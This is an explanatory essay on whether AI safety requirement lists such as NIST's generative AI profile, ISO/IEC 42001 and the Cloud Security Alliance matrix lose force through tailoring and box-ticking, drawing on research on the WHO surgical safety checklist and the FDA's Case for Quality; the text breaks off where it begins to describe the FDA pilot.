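# Do long AI safety checklists get weaker when engineering teams have to accept them?

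## How a long safety checklist can lose force

A requirement set lists what a team must do, or show it has done, before or while people use its system. A checklist is the shortest form, with one line and one box per item. Aviation, medicine and structural engineering have long relied on checklists, and Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, the home page of a research project on the subject, credits those checklists with saving lives. Companies that build AI systems now face similar lists, which cover areas such as security testing, privacy, fairness and what to do when a system misbehaves.

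The people who write these lists often don't carry them out. Standards bodies, government agencies, industry associations and a company's own policy staff do much of the writing, while the work falls to engineers, data scientists and product managers who also have a release date to meet. These teams can argue that an item makes no sense for their product, ask for an exemption, put the work off, or only fill in the form. An organisation that wants the work done therefore has a reason to make the list acceptable to them, and outsiders have a reason to wonder what was left out as a result.

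Part of the engineers' power comes from the way the rules are written. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, point out that an engineer can know that human oversight matters and still not know what form it should take, who should exercise it, or at which stage. Whoever turns the general rule into a specific piece of work has to make choices.

### How long the lists are

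The generative AI profile that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published in July 2024 contains 212 suggested actions, counted by their printed identification numbers: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The accompanying press notice, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, puts the total at "just over 200". These actions are in addition to the activities in NIST's general framework for AI risk, which its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes as voluntary and under revision.

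ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually known by its number, 42001, is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. An annex lists "controls", meaning measures that maintain or change a risk. Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, and Mohandas both count 38 controls, which Mohandas sorts under nine objectives. The list is short compared with the American one, but the standard also has seven mandatory clauses on matters such as leadership, planning and internal audit, and the four pages of controls are followed by twenty-five pages of guidance on carrying them out.

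The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a longer list. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports that the July 2026 edition has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with four more objectives than the previous edition. It also has a 320-question questionnaire for assessing them. The OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, gives bank examiners a shorter framework of 16 components for judging how banks use AI, with headings as broad as "Testing" and "Privacy".

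These counts are a poor guide to how much work each list involves. One NIST action, on incident plans for AI bought from outside suppliers, includes six tasks, among them regular rehearsals and a check against breach-reporting law. The ISO/IEC items are broader still, and in Bregkou's mapping that standard leaves no gap for 145 of the Alliance's 247 objectives. Different people are also responsible for different items. Some NIST actions are for lawyers or purchasing staff, such as the one on putting evaluation rights into supplier contracts, and the Alliance divides its guidance among five roles, ranging from model supplier to customer.

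The counts also don't show how much the items differ in importance. One of NIST's 212 suggestions is that developers devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Another is that they evaluate the use of sentiment analysis to gauge how users feel about the system's content.

Lists of this kind change a lot before anyone has to use them. A public working group of 2,500 members gave input to the NIST profile, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. The law firm Hogan Lovells told its clients that the April 2024 draft had more than 400 possible actions. NIST then took public comments, including some from SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 information and software companies. The final list was about half as long as the draft. Its length alone doesn't show whether the profile got weaker, because an editor can halve a list by merging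 duplicates, which loses nothing, or by cutting the items that would have stopped a bad release.

### What can happen to one item

Suppose a company decides to use the NIST profile, which includes an action to verify that fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, and it can undo safeguards the original developer put in.

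That decision is adoption, and it doesn't change the product by itself. The organisation usually then tailors the list, which means changing, dropping or adding requirements to fit a particular project or workplace. A company that never fine-tunes a model, for example, can drop the requirements on fine-tuning without losing any protection. NIST expects this, and its profile leaves each organisation to work out which actions apply. ISO/IEC requires an organisation to write a "statement of applicability" that gives a reason for every control it includes or leaves out, and designated managers have to approve whatever risk remains. The Cloud Security Alliance also has users select the controls that fit their role and systems. Under all three, the organisation that has to do the work also decides how much of the list applies to it.

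Unlike tailoring, a waiver leaves the requirement in force. The company still requires the fine-tuning check, but someone with the authority to refuse gives one project recorded permission to skip it. If the person signing has no real power to refuse, the signature only records a decision the project had already made. NASA's software rules cover this point at some length.

Compliance means meeting the requirement, and it matters a great deal who confirms it. The evidence can be the team's own records, an audit, or direct observation of the work. The Alliance's registry accepts two of these: a company's own assessment at Level 1 and a third-party audit at Level 2. A team's records show only that somebody filled them in. An auditor can ask for the test results behind them. An observer can see whether anyone ran the test, but observation takes time, and few organisations can do much of it.

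Box-ticking means recording a requirement as met without doing the work it was meant to bring about. This would be easy with the fine-tuning item. One team might rerun its full set of safety tests on the modified model and fix what it finds, while another tries five prompts, sees nothing alarming and moves on. Both could write "verified" without lying, because the item does not specify how much testing counts as verification. Prégent and Grinbaum describe a related worry from the research literature, that people who have answered every question on an ethics checklist will believe their answers guarantee compliance. They still use a checklist in their own training course, but they treat it as a prompt for argument, tell participants that it is incomplete, and expect them to add to it.

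Effectiveness, finally, is the reduction in actual harm or failure that the list brings about. Standards writers use the word more loosely. ISO/IEC defines it as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities and achieves planned results, so a company that planned twelve review meetings and held them could cite those meetings as evidence of effectiveness. But a company can comply fully with a requirement that does no good. A note to the same standard's definition of a control says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

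Stringency is how much a requirement demands and what happens if a team does not meet it. Acceptability, or buy-in, is how reasonable and worthwhile the people who must carry out a requirement think it is. The two can vary independently. For example, engineers may readily accept a demanding test if it catches real faults, but resent a trivial form.

### Weakened on paper and weakened in practice

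Writers can weaken a checklist on paper by deleting requirements or changing their verbs. NIST advises developers to "consider disclosing" to users that they are dealing with generative AI. A team can satisfy that by discussing disclosure and deciding against it. Without the word "consider", the team would have to disclose to comply. Writers can also narrow a requirement's scope, so that the fine-tuning check applies only to the largest models, or keep the wording but remove the penalty.

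A checklist weakens in practice when its text stays the same but people skip the work or do it only for show. This is harder for outsiders to detect than a change to the text, which anyone can spot by comparing two editions of the policy. A team that tried five prompts leaves almost the same record as a team that ran the full tests.

Fixing either problem can cause the other. If managers find that teams are ticking boxes, they may cut the list down to what teams will really do, which may remove items that mattered. If a critic then gets those items restored, the engineers have more to cover in the same number of hours, so each item gets less attention and the box-ticking returns. An organisation can avoid this by spending money to hire testers, automate the dull checks, or run audits that catch empty records. On a fixed budget, though, a longer list means less care for each item.

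Low acceptability also does not reliably show that a check should be removed. Engineers often know which checks have never caught anything, and when they complain about those, removing them improves the list. But engineers also have to do the work the checks require, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Under another item in the NIST profile, developers set minimum thresholds that a system must pass before release. This item is among the most likely to delay a launch, and a team under pressure could object to it for that reason, even though the ability to delay a launch is what makes it useful. Microsoft warns that people may misuse or ignore checklists that are not grounded in practitioners' needs. This is a good reason to consult engineers, but it does not help decide which of their objections to accept.

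### An invented example

The following arithmetic uses made-up numbers to show how the two kinds of weakening trade off.

Give each item a number of points for the risk it removes if a team does it properly, and multiply by the share of the time that the team really does it. The protection that the whole list provides is the sum:

protection = sum over all items of (risk removed if done) × (share of the time it is really done)

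A hypothetical list of 100 items would remove 50 points of risk if a team did everything on it. The strongest thirty items are worth 1 point each, the weakest thirty are worth 0.2 points each, and the middle forty make up the rest. The engineers find the list unreasonable and do each item only 30% of the time, so it removes 15 points of risk, although their records may show all 100 items as complete. Management then cuts the list to thirty items, the engineers accept it, and they do each item 80% of the time.

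| List | Points if fully done | Share really done | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Thirty kept at random | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Thirty kept at random, never skipped | 15 | 100% | 15 |
| The strongest thirty | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| The weakest thirty | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

If management picks the thirty items to keep at random, protection falls on average (as the table shows), even though the engineers complete a much larger share of the list. If they completed every item, the short list would only match the protection of the long list that they mostly ignored. Protection rises by more than half if management keeps the thirty strongest items, but falls by about two thirds if it keeps the thirty weakest. The company's compliance figures improve even in that last case.

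In the table, a shortened list does better than the original when the share of protective value it keeps, multiplied by the new rate of execution, exceeds the old rate of execution. The strongest thirty items hold 60% of the value, so they do better than the full list if engineers do them more than half the time. The weakest thirty hold only 12%, so they do worse even if engineers do them every time. Whether shortening the list helps therefore depends mostly on which items are removed and how much real execution rises, and little on how many items are removed.

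The example makes two assumptions that real teams may break. One is that the 30% is spread evenly over the long list, when people who skip work usually choose what to skip. If the engineers had been doing only the strongest thirty items, and doing them every time, the long list would already have yielded 30 points, and cutting it to those thirty at 80% would lower the total to 24. If they had been doing only the weakest thirty, perhaps because those were quickest, they would have had 6 points, and cutting the list to the strongest thirty would raise the total to 24. An average rate of execution can therefore mislead badly, and it helps to know which items people were skipping before anyone changed the list.

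The example also adds up the items' points as though each item worked alone, but some depend on each other. A test for dangerous capabilities does little good if the company has no plan for halting a release when the test comes back positive, so dropping the plan reduces safety by more than the plan's own points. Other items conflict. Prégent and Grinbaum cite audit logs, which make it easier to hold somebody accountable for what a system did but create a privacy risk because they store more data. When two items conflict like this, doing both improves safety by less than their combined points suggest.

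### Questions for any list

The same few questions apply to a surgical checklist, a NASA software standard and an AI company's safety policy.

- **What did the list require?** An item that a team can meet by holding a discussion is easy to comply with, and a high compliance rate for it means little.
- **Who could change it?** The engineers, their managers, an independent official and a regulator have different reasons for agreeing to a change.
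- **What did they drop or soften?** The count of items is not enough, because a list can lose most of its entries and little of its value, or the other way round.
- **How did anyone check that people did the work?** A signed form, an audit and an observer in the room can give three different rates of compliance for the same team in the same week.
- **What happened to harm?** This is usually the hardest to answer, since serious failures are rare, and a company can go years without one whether its list works or not.

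## The surgical safety checklist

Surgery provides the best data on how checklists affect harm. Hospitals record deaths and complications whether or not they use a checklist, and thousands have adopted versions of the one that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008. It has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three pauses.

### What the list requires

Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* gives the wording of the first pause, before the anaesthetic. The nurse and the anaesthetist make sure that the patient has confirmed their identity, the operation, its site on the body and their consent. They check the mark on the skin, the anaesthesia machine, the drugs and the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. They also review the patient's allergies and the risks of a difficult airway and heavy bleeding.

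The second pause comes just before the first cut. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient and the operation again, and check whether the patient has had antibiotics. Then they discuss what might go wrong, under the heading "Anticipated Critical Events". In ACHC's version (*Surgical Safety Checklist*, 2024), the surgeon describes any critical or unusual steps and estimates how long the case will take and how much blood the patient will lose. The anaesthetist raises any concerns specific to the patient, and the nurses confirm sterility and mention any equipment problems. At the third pause, before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms the name of the procedure, the labels on specimens and the count of instruments, sponges and needles. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

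The WHO checklist has 19 items, but researchers who split up the compound ones count 22 or 28. *How Much and What Local Adaptation Is Acceptable?* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2021) counts 22 and sorts them into 12 "process checks" and 10 "conversation prompts". In a process check, staff verify a fact against another source, such as the patient's wristband. In a conversation prompt, they share information that others in the room may not have, such as the surgeon's worry about a difficult step.

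WHO tells hospitals that "additions and modifications to fit local practice are encouraged", but Fridrich and colleagues note that, under the implementation guide, hospitals should never remove the conversation prompts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) offers a self-test for hospitals that have changed the checklist, *Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist?* Its questions include whether staff will read every item aloud rather than rely on memory.

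### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist, in cities from Seattle and London to Manila and New Delhi. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks. But *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) points out that five of the eight hospitals had no significant improvement, and that death and complication rates at the start were higher than those US hospitals report.

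A much larger test came from the Canadian province of Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals, from July 2010, to publish the share of operations in which they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had started using a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* compares three months of operations before that date with three months after it. It covers 101 hospitals, with 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after.

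Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, after adjustment for differences between patients, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, which could be due to chance. *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016) also found no improvement in children. Complications occurred in 4.08% of cases in a full year before the mandate and 4.12% in a full year after it.

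The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit, though people often cite it as showing that the checklist did nothing. The best estimate was a 9% fall in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. A halving of deaths, as in 2009, is far outside that range. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% were real, it would amount to about 64 fewer deaths in three months across the province.

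### Two explanations for Ontario

Lucian Leape, who wrote the editorial published with the Ontario paper, thought the checklist had probably failed because it "was not actually used". The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the main passages. Leape argued that complications fall when staff perform the actions on a checklist, and that ticking the boxes achieves nothing. "Gaming is universal", he wrote, arguing that if a hospital requires the form, whoever fills it in will tick every box. He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that sent in their checklist were using a standard version unchanged, and took this as a sign that nobody had done the team building that local adaptation requires.

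Urbach and colleagues answered their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* later in 2014. They thought it more likely that the early studies had overestimated the checklist's benefit. Earlier research suggested that perfect medical care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, so a one-page list could hardly halve them. Hospitals had also been doing many of the items for years. Accreditation bodies already required staff to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity, and oxygen monitoring had been standard in North America for decades. A before-and-after comparison without a control group also can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes over the same period, including the extra care people take when they know researchers are watching.

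The two explanations could both be true. The early effect could have been inflated, and Ontario's teams could also have skipped much of the list. Researchers can check only the second by watching operations.

### Records compared with observation

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010, and the provincial figure never fell below 98% after that. A nurse in the room usually decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

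*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews conducted in 2011 with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon explained that nurses "are biased to mark it complete", because otherwise a manager would want to know why the operation had gone ahead. Interviews can't show how often this happened, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. But this is direct testimony from the relevant hospitals and period, and it supports Leape.

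Studies elsewhere have measured the gap between reported use of the checklist and what teams do. In Colorado, more than 90% of hospitals that answered a survey said they used the state's version. Biffl and colleagues then trained operating-room staff at ten hospitals to observe 854 operations without telling the teams. Teams confirmed the right patient and procedure in 95% to 99% of cases, but introduced themselves in only 30%, discussed expected blood loss in 19% and discussed the length of the operation in 16%. Biffl and colleagues also cite a British study by Pickering and colleagues, which covered 294 operations. Audits showed checklist use in 95% of cases, but observers saw the team share all the information in 55%.

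Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen and compared the video with the patients' electronic records. Staff completed 47% of the items on the local 28-item checklist, but 89% were recorded as complete. The final pause took place in 80% of operations but was recorded in 93%.

The Danish researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. They did not count an anaesthetist's silent check of the machine, so the 47% probably understates how many checks staff did. It is still a fair measure of how much staff told each other, which is the purpose of reading a list aloud. Staff had also agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual.

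A record can also look good because of how the hospital defines compliance. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected self-reported data on 8,622 operations and reported a compliance rate of 91%. They counted a section as applied if staff had completed at least one item in it. Teams had used all three sections in 79% of operations.

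So Leape was almost certainly right that the 98% figure overstated real use, but that doesn't show that full use would have halved deaths. At a Dutch hospital studied by van Klei and colleagues (2012), staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, yet deaths still fell significantly after the hospital introduced it. If incomplete use were enough to eliminate the benefit, that hospital should have seen no significant fall in deaths, like the hospitals in Ontario.

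### Full and partial completion

The Dutch study is also the usual source for the claim that a checklist works only when teams complete all of it. Urbach and colleagues quote its results, which compare patients' odds of dying with the odds before the hospital had a checklist. The odds were 0.23 times as high when teams completed every item, 1.16 times as high when they completed some, and 1.57 times as high when they completed none. Chance could explain the increase for partly completed checklists.

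The last figure is a reason to distrust the first. Nobody had a checklist in the earlier period, so patients who still went without one afterwards should have died at roughly the old rate. Instead, their odds of dying were 57% higher, presumably because staff skip the checklist when a patient arrives in a bad state and there is no time. This leaves healthier patients in the fully completed group, so that group's results overstate the checklist's benefit. The same pattern appears in the later Swiss data, where emergencies made up 45% of the operations in which staff used no section of the list, but only 18% of those in which they used all three.

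Comparisons between hospitals have a similar problem. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies in which hospitals with higher adherence were more likely to reduce complications. But a well-run hospital may complete its checklists and also have fewer complications for other reasons. The difference between full and partial completion may well be real, but we can't tell from these studies how large it is.

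### A randomised trial and a voluntary programme

When the Ontario paper appeared, nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported one from two Norwegian hospitals. It used a "stepped wedge" design, in which every group of staff eventually gets the checklist, in a random order. Groups still waiting are compared with groups that have started, so a general improvement in surgery over the same months isn't credited to the checklist.

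In the study by Haugen and colleagues, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, according to O'Leary and colleagues. Haugen and colleagues call the fall in complications robust, but claim only "some reduction in mortality". This is the best evidence that the checklist can work in a rich country with good hospitals. Some doubt remains because staff knew when they had started using the checklist, and two hospitals are a small sample.

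Most of the Ontario patients had day surgery, which kept the overall death rate low, but this doesn't fully explain why Ontario saw so little benefit. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate went from 1.71% to 1.58%, a much smaller fall than in Norway from about the same starting point. The complication figures are harder to compare because Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records. They acknowledge that these records capture complications less well than a review of patients' charts and may have hidden a change.

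A programme in South Carolina is the main example of what can happen when hospitals want the checklist. Hospitals joined it voluntarily, and Haynes and colleagues (2017) evaluated it. Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, report that it reduced deaths by 22%, and attribute the result to strong and sustained implementation. They contrast this with Ontario, where they say there was little organised implementation. (Of Ontario's 101 hospitals, 97 told Urbach and colleagues that they had used some special intervention or educational programme, but the province did not require team training.)

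Self-selection severely limits the South Carolina result. A hospital that volunteers for a demanding safety programme probably has managers who care about safety and surgeons who will put up with change. It may also be improving in other ways, so its deaths might have fallen without the checklist. The result is reasonable evidence that willing hospitals can improve while using the list, but poor evidence of how much the list contributed. It also can't show what would happen if someone made an unwilling hospital more enthusiastic.

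Urbach and colleagues tried to test whether enthusiasm mattered by assuming that hospitals which adopted the checklist early were keener than those which waited for the deadline. They found no difference in results. Adoption date is a crude measure of buy-in, though, because all of these hospitals adopted the checklist within about two years, and more than a third started in the same month.

The Incidental Economist compares Ontario's checklist with a different kind, which Peter Pronovost introduced in 108 intensive care units in Michigan to prevent infections from catheters. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The Michigan staff received training, a cart stocked with the right supplies, and regular reports on their own infection rates. Staff who did not follow the steps were stopped, except in emergencies. The Incidental Economist suggests that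 the results may have differed because Pronovost's team worked hard to win over the doctors. But the Michigan programme was also stricter than Ontario's, where a nurse who noticed a skipped item had little backing to halt the operation.

### What hospitals remove and add

Hospitals are free to tailor the checklist, and all 155 versions that Solsky, Berry and colleagues (2020) collected for *World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist Modification* differed from WHO's. The median hospital added 13 items and removed 5, ending up with 36, compared with 28 in the original by their count. The most common additions were items on implants or special equipment (84% of lists), prevention of blood clots (75%) and the patient's position on the table (63%).

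Hospitals removed the pulse oximeter check more often than any teamwork item, and it was missing from 75% of the lists. Where every patient already has an oximeter, dropping the reminder probably does no harm. But the next four most commonly removed items, each missing from 39% to 48% of lists, all came from the "Anticipated Critical Events" conversation. Some lists also left out the surgeon (12%) or the anaesthetist (14%) entirely.

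Fridrich and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern in 24 checklists from 18 Swiss hospitals. These had a median of 15.5 process checks, against WHO's 12, but only 4 conversation prompts, against WHO's 10. Some prompts were lost through rewording. For example, 19 of the 24 lists still covered equipment problems at the second pause, but 13 of those 19 had turned the open question into something to verify. This kind of weakening on paper would not show up in a count of deleted items.

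The table's first column shows how many Swiss hospitals' lists kept each item in any form, and the second shows how often observers saw Colorado teams cover it before the first incision.

| Item before the first cut | Swiss lists that include it | Colorado operations in which the team covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 96% | 95–99% |
| Procedure | 92% | 95–99% |
| Site of the operation | 88% | 91% |
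| Anaesthetist's concerns | 75% | 39% |
| Essential images on display | 58% | 36% |
| Expected length of operation | 46% | 16% |
| Expected blood loss | 38% | 19% |
| Team introductions | 25% | 30% |

The items that the Swiss hospitals deleted are mostly the ones that the Colorado teams skipped, though the match is only suggestive because these are different hospitals in different countries. Deleting items that people already skip raises the compliance rate without changing anyone's behaviour. According to the 2022 Swiss paper, short checklists may show better compliance but do less good.

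The value of the deleted conversations is less clear. Biffl and colleagues, who are surgeons, accept that people who work together every day may not need to introduce themselves, and that blood loss hardly needs discussing before a routine hernia repair. Fridrich and colleagues think introductions are essential because they make it easier for junior staff to speak up later. They also cite a counter-argument from Catchpole and Russ, who hold that a team needs good teamwork to use a checklist honestly, so a prompt on a form can't be relied on to create that teamwork.

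No study here compares deaths under checklists with and without the prompts. The Ontario results varied little between versions of the checklist, but only nine hospitals had written their own, so only a very large effect would have been detectable.

### Why staff change the list

Turley and colleagues interviewed 51 surgeons, nurses, anaesthetists and administrators in five rich countries. Several said that changing the checklist gave local staff a sense of ownership, and a New Zealand administrator said surgeons accepted the checklist because they had a say in what it looked like. However, most of those interviewed had inherited their checklist or been assigned it, and had played no part in changing it. If taking part in the changes is what wins people over, the benefit fades as the staff who took part leave.

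Some of the changes they described were sensible. One British anaesthetist's team moved the discussion of blood loss to a meeting before the operation, because it is too late to get matched blood once the patient is asleep. Other hospitals added items after accidents. A New Zealand team removed the question about the anaesthesia machine because someone was already assigned to check the machine and staff found the question "a little bit offensive".

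In the Canadian interviews, changes made to fit the list into existing routines sometimes defeated its purpose. Staff altered who had to be present and where they went through each part, so the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses might never discuss the patient together. Small hospitals tended to waive the introductions. Gagliardi and colleagues report that most of those interviewed had changed the list considerably, and thought changes so necessary that they did not worry about preserving the original. Leape treated an unmodified list as a sign of poor engagement, but these interviews show that heavy modification can be just as bad a sign.

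Staff also make changes to protect themselves. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* describes a team that left spaces for a signature and date off its checklist. Staff feared that if they signed and someone later found a mistake, they would be held responsible for the harm. The team considered this and a few other small changes essential for the checklist to be accepted. Omitting the spaces removed no safety check, but it meant that no one could be held to account for ticking a check that hadn't been done.

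Gillespie and Marshall (2015), in *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that hospitals keep using a checklist for longer when clinicians help to adapt it and doctors lead its introduction. The evidence was thin, because the studies seldom described how staff adapted the checklist, and those that checked whether use lasted followed staff for a year at most.

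Hospitals can raise completion rates without cutting items from the checklist. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a hospital where the surgeon had led the whole checklist and teams completed every item 54% of the time. After the hospital gave each team member the part most relevant to their job, full completion rose to 97% and was still at that level 18 months later.

### Recent attempts at careful adaptation

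*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović et al., 2025) describes how the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, sent a draft checklist to all its surgical departments, collected comments from surgeons and nurses, and held meetings until they agreed. The hospital then tested the agreed version in four eye operations, where it took less than four minutes, and introduced it hospital-wide in April 2023.

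The final version was longer than WHO's. It had spaces to record six times, from the patient's arrival to departure, because the hospital wanted to study how it used its operating rooms. It also required signatures from the lead surgeon and the head of the anaesthesia team, the opposite of the Ethiopian decision.

In the first year after the consultation, staff filled in 78% of the form on average. The director then sent a letter saying that the checklist was mandatory, the quality department met each department head, and an internal audit reviewed the forms. Completeness rose to 86%, 92% and finally 95%, and the section for staff names and signatures reached 100%. Most of the measured improvement followed these reminders and audits, though the hospital had no comparison group that skipped the consultation. The hospital also checked only the forms and did not observe operations, and the Copenhagen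 videos show that a well-filled form may be weak evidence of what staff did.

A West African project took a more formal approach to adapting a related WHO checklist for childbirth. According to *Adapting the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist*, advisory groups in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Guinea scored each item for relevance before anyone could change it, and health workers then tried out the draft. The groups removed no items, added two and made small changes to 27. This suggests that hospitals can tailor a list without losing items, at least if they make people justify each deletion. It doesn't yet show whether mothers or babies were safer.

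### From a one-page list to a long engineering list

Some of this probably applies to engineers with a list of several hundred requirements. The gap between what was recorded and what was done is the most likely to carry over. It appeared in every setting where someone checked, even among trained professionals with a patient in front of them, and there is no obvious reason why software teams would fill in forms more honestly.

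The surgical evidence also suggests that a list's length isn't the only reason people just tick boxes. In Copenhagen the second pause took a median of about 40 seconds, yet staff covered less than half of its items. Cutting NIST's 212 suggested actions to 20 would save engineers a lot of work, but it wouldn't guarantee that they did the remaining 20 properly.

AI teams that tailor a safety checklist may repeat the mistake of surgical teams, which kept the items with a definite answer and dropped the ones that required them to stop and talk. WHO told hospitals in its guide not to remove those discussion items, but many did anyway because nobody had to approve the change. An AI team making the same mistake would keep "confirm that the test report is on file" and drop "discuss what could go wrong after release".

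Other features of surgery have no good equivalent in engineering. The surgical checklist works by getting everyone in one room to stop at the same moment, while an engineering list may take months and involve people who never meet. Most surgical items also take only seconds, because they remind people to confirm or mention something. An engineering requirement can create weeks of new work, so engineers have a much stronger reason to negotiate it away, and sometimes a better argument for doing so.

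An auditor can inspect the results of an engineering team's safety test and rerun it, but can't check a conversation in an operating room unless someone filmed it. This advantage only helps if the auditor looks past the paperwork, which auditors in heavy industry often fail to do.

Outcome data is the hardest part of the surgical research to reproduce for AI. The Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations with a clear count of deaths, which was enough data to rule out a halving of deaths but not to detect a fall of a tenth. An AI company releases a handful of major models a year, and they differ from each other far more than two groups of surgical patients do.

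## Medical device rules and the FDA's Case for Quality

Medical device makers resemble AI companies more closely than surgical teams do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects them against a long list of requirements. The FDA came to believe that this system led manufacturers to put their effort into paperwork. It then offered some of them lighter oversight if they agreed to a different kind of examination, and much of the industry welcomed the offer.

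### What a device maker must do

The main rule is a federal regulation called Part 820. It requires a device company to set up a quality system, follow its own procedures and keep records that prove it did so. It doesn't specify how to build a particular device, such as a pacemaker.

Design controls are a large part of the medical device rules. A company starts with a plan and a written list of what the device has to do. Engineers turn that list into drawings, code and specifications, and hold formal reviews along the way. They then have to verify that the design matches the list, and validate that the finished device meets its users' needs in real or simulated use. The company keeps a record of this work, including later changes.

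The company manages risk throughout the design work. It lists the ways the device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, reduces the risks and records what remains. Software needs further records under IEC 62304, the usual international standard. Developers classify software by the harm a failure could cause, then document its requirements, tests, versions and known bugs, in more detail when the potential harm is greater.

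Once a device is on sale, the company must investigate complaints and run a process called corrective and preventive action, or CAPA. For example, if an infusion pump sometimes delivers a double dose, the company must find the cause, fix it and confirm that the fix worked.

FDA investigators visit plants, read the procedures and check samples of records to see whether staff followed the procedures. They list apparent violations on Form 483. The agency then decides whether the plant needs no action, voluntary action or official action, which can include a public warning letter. Silverman (2014), in *Update on FDA Medical Device Quality Initiatives*, counts 122 warning letters in 2012, or 3.8% of inspections.

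### The FDA's 2011 finding

In October 2011 the FDA published *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*, which drew on interviews with companies and outside experts and on databases of recalls and injuries. According to Newberger's *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality* (2011), companies told the agency they often had to put compliance ahead of quality, because a compliance lapse was more likely to bring a Form 483 or a warning letter. They also complained that investigators differed in how they applied the same rules.

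Their most worrying complaint was that the system discouraged safety improvements. When a company made a device safer, the FDA often required it to update or recall older devices already in use, so some companies had a reason not to fix a known weakness. Greenlight Guru, a software vendor, also quotes an FDA finding that the system did not encourage the agency's own investigators to "go beyond regulations to actively seek out quality issues".

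Companies that would benefit from lighter regulation supplied much of this evidence. Reports of serious adverse events had outpaced the industry's growth by 8% a year since 2001, but Newberger points out that the FDA had not adjusted them for the number of devices in use. The 2011 report is therefore better evidence about companies' incentives than about whether devices were getting worse.

The FDA's inspection results suggest that something was wrong. Figures from Silverman, who then ran the FDA's device compliance office, show that 225 inspections ended in official action in 2005 and 260 in 2013, with the same problems turning up "year after year". Sklamberg, Shuren and Plaisier write in *The Case for Quality* that the share of such inspections stayed flat in the four years after the FDA's analysis. Silverman thought companies were fixing the items on the form "to the exclusion of systemic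 fixes", according to Citeline's *Root Cause Analysis A Key Element Of FDA's 'Case For Quality'*.

Flat results could also mean that the FDA was enforcing its rules too gently. In a 2018 statement reprinted by Yuma News Now, Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said that increased oversight had improved compliance. The agency had increased its annual foreign inspections by 243% over a decade. But the companies said they were already improving compliance but hurting quality, so his statement doesn't settle whether enforcement was too gentle.

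### How the appraisal programme works

The FDA launched the Case for Quality in 2011 to move attention from compliance to quality. In one of the small trials that began the program, investigators inspecting up to five makers of battery-powered implants focused on whatever most affected the device's quality. The FDA started the main pilot in January 2018 with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private body.

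The pilot used a "maturity model" called CMMI, a catalogue of good working practices with levels for how well an organisation carries them out. The FDA's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results* describes what the agency learned from earlier users of the model, including the US Defense Department. Suppliers adopted practices they couldn't sustain when a customer required them to reach a certain level. When managers imposed the model as a checklist, people stopped behaving during appraisals as they did in their normal work. The FDA therefore set no minimum score.

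A manufacturing site went through the pilot as follows:

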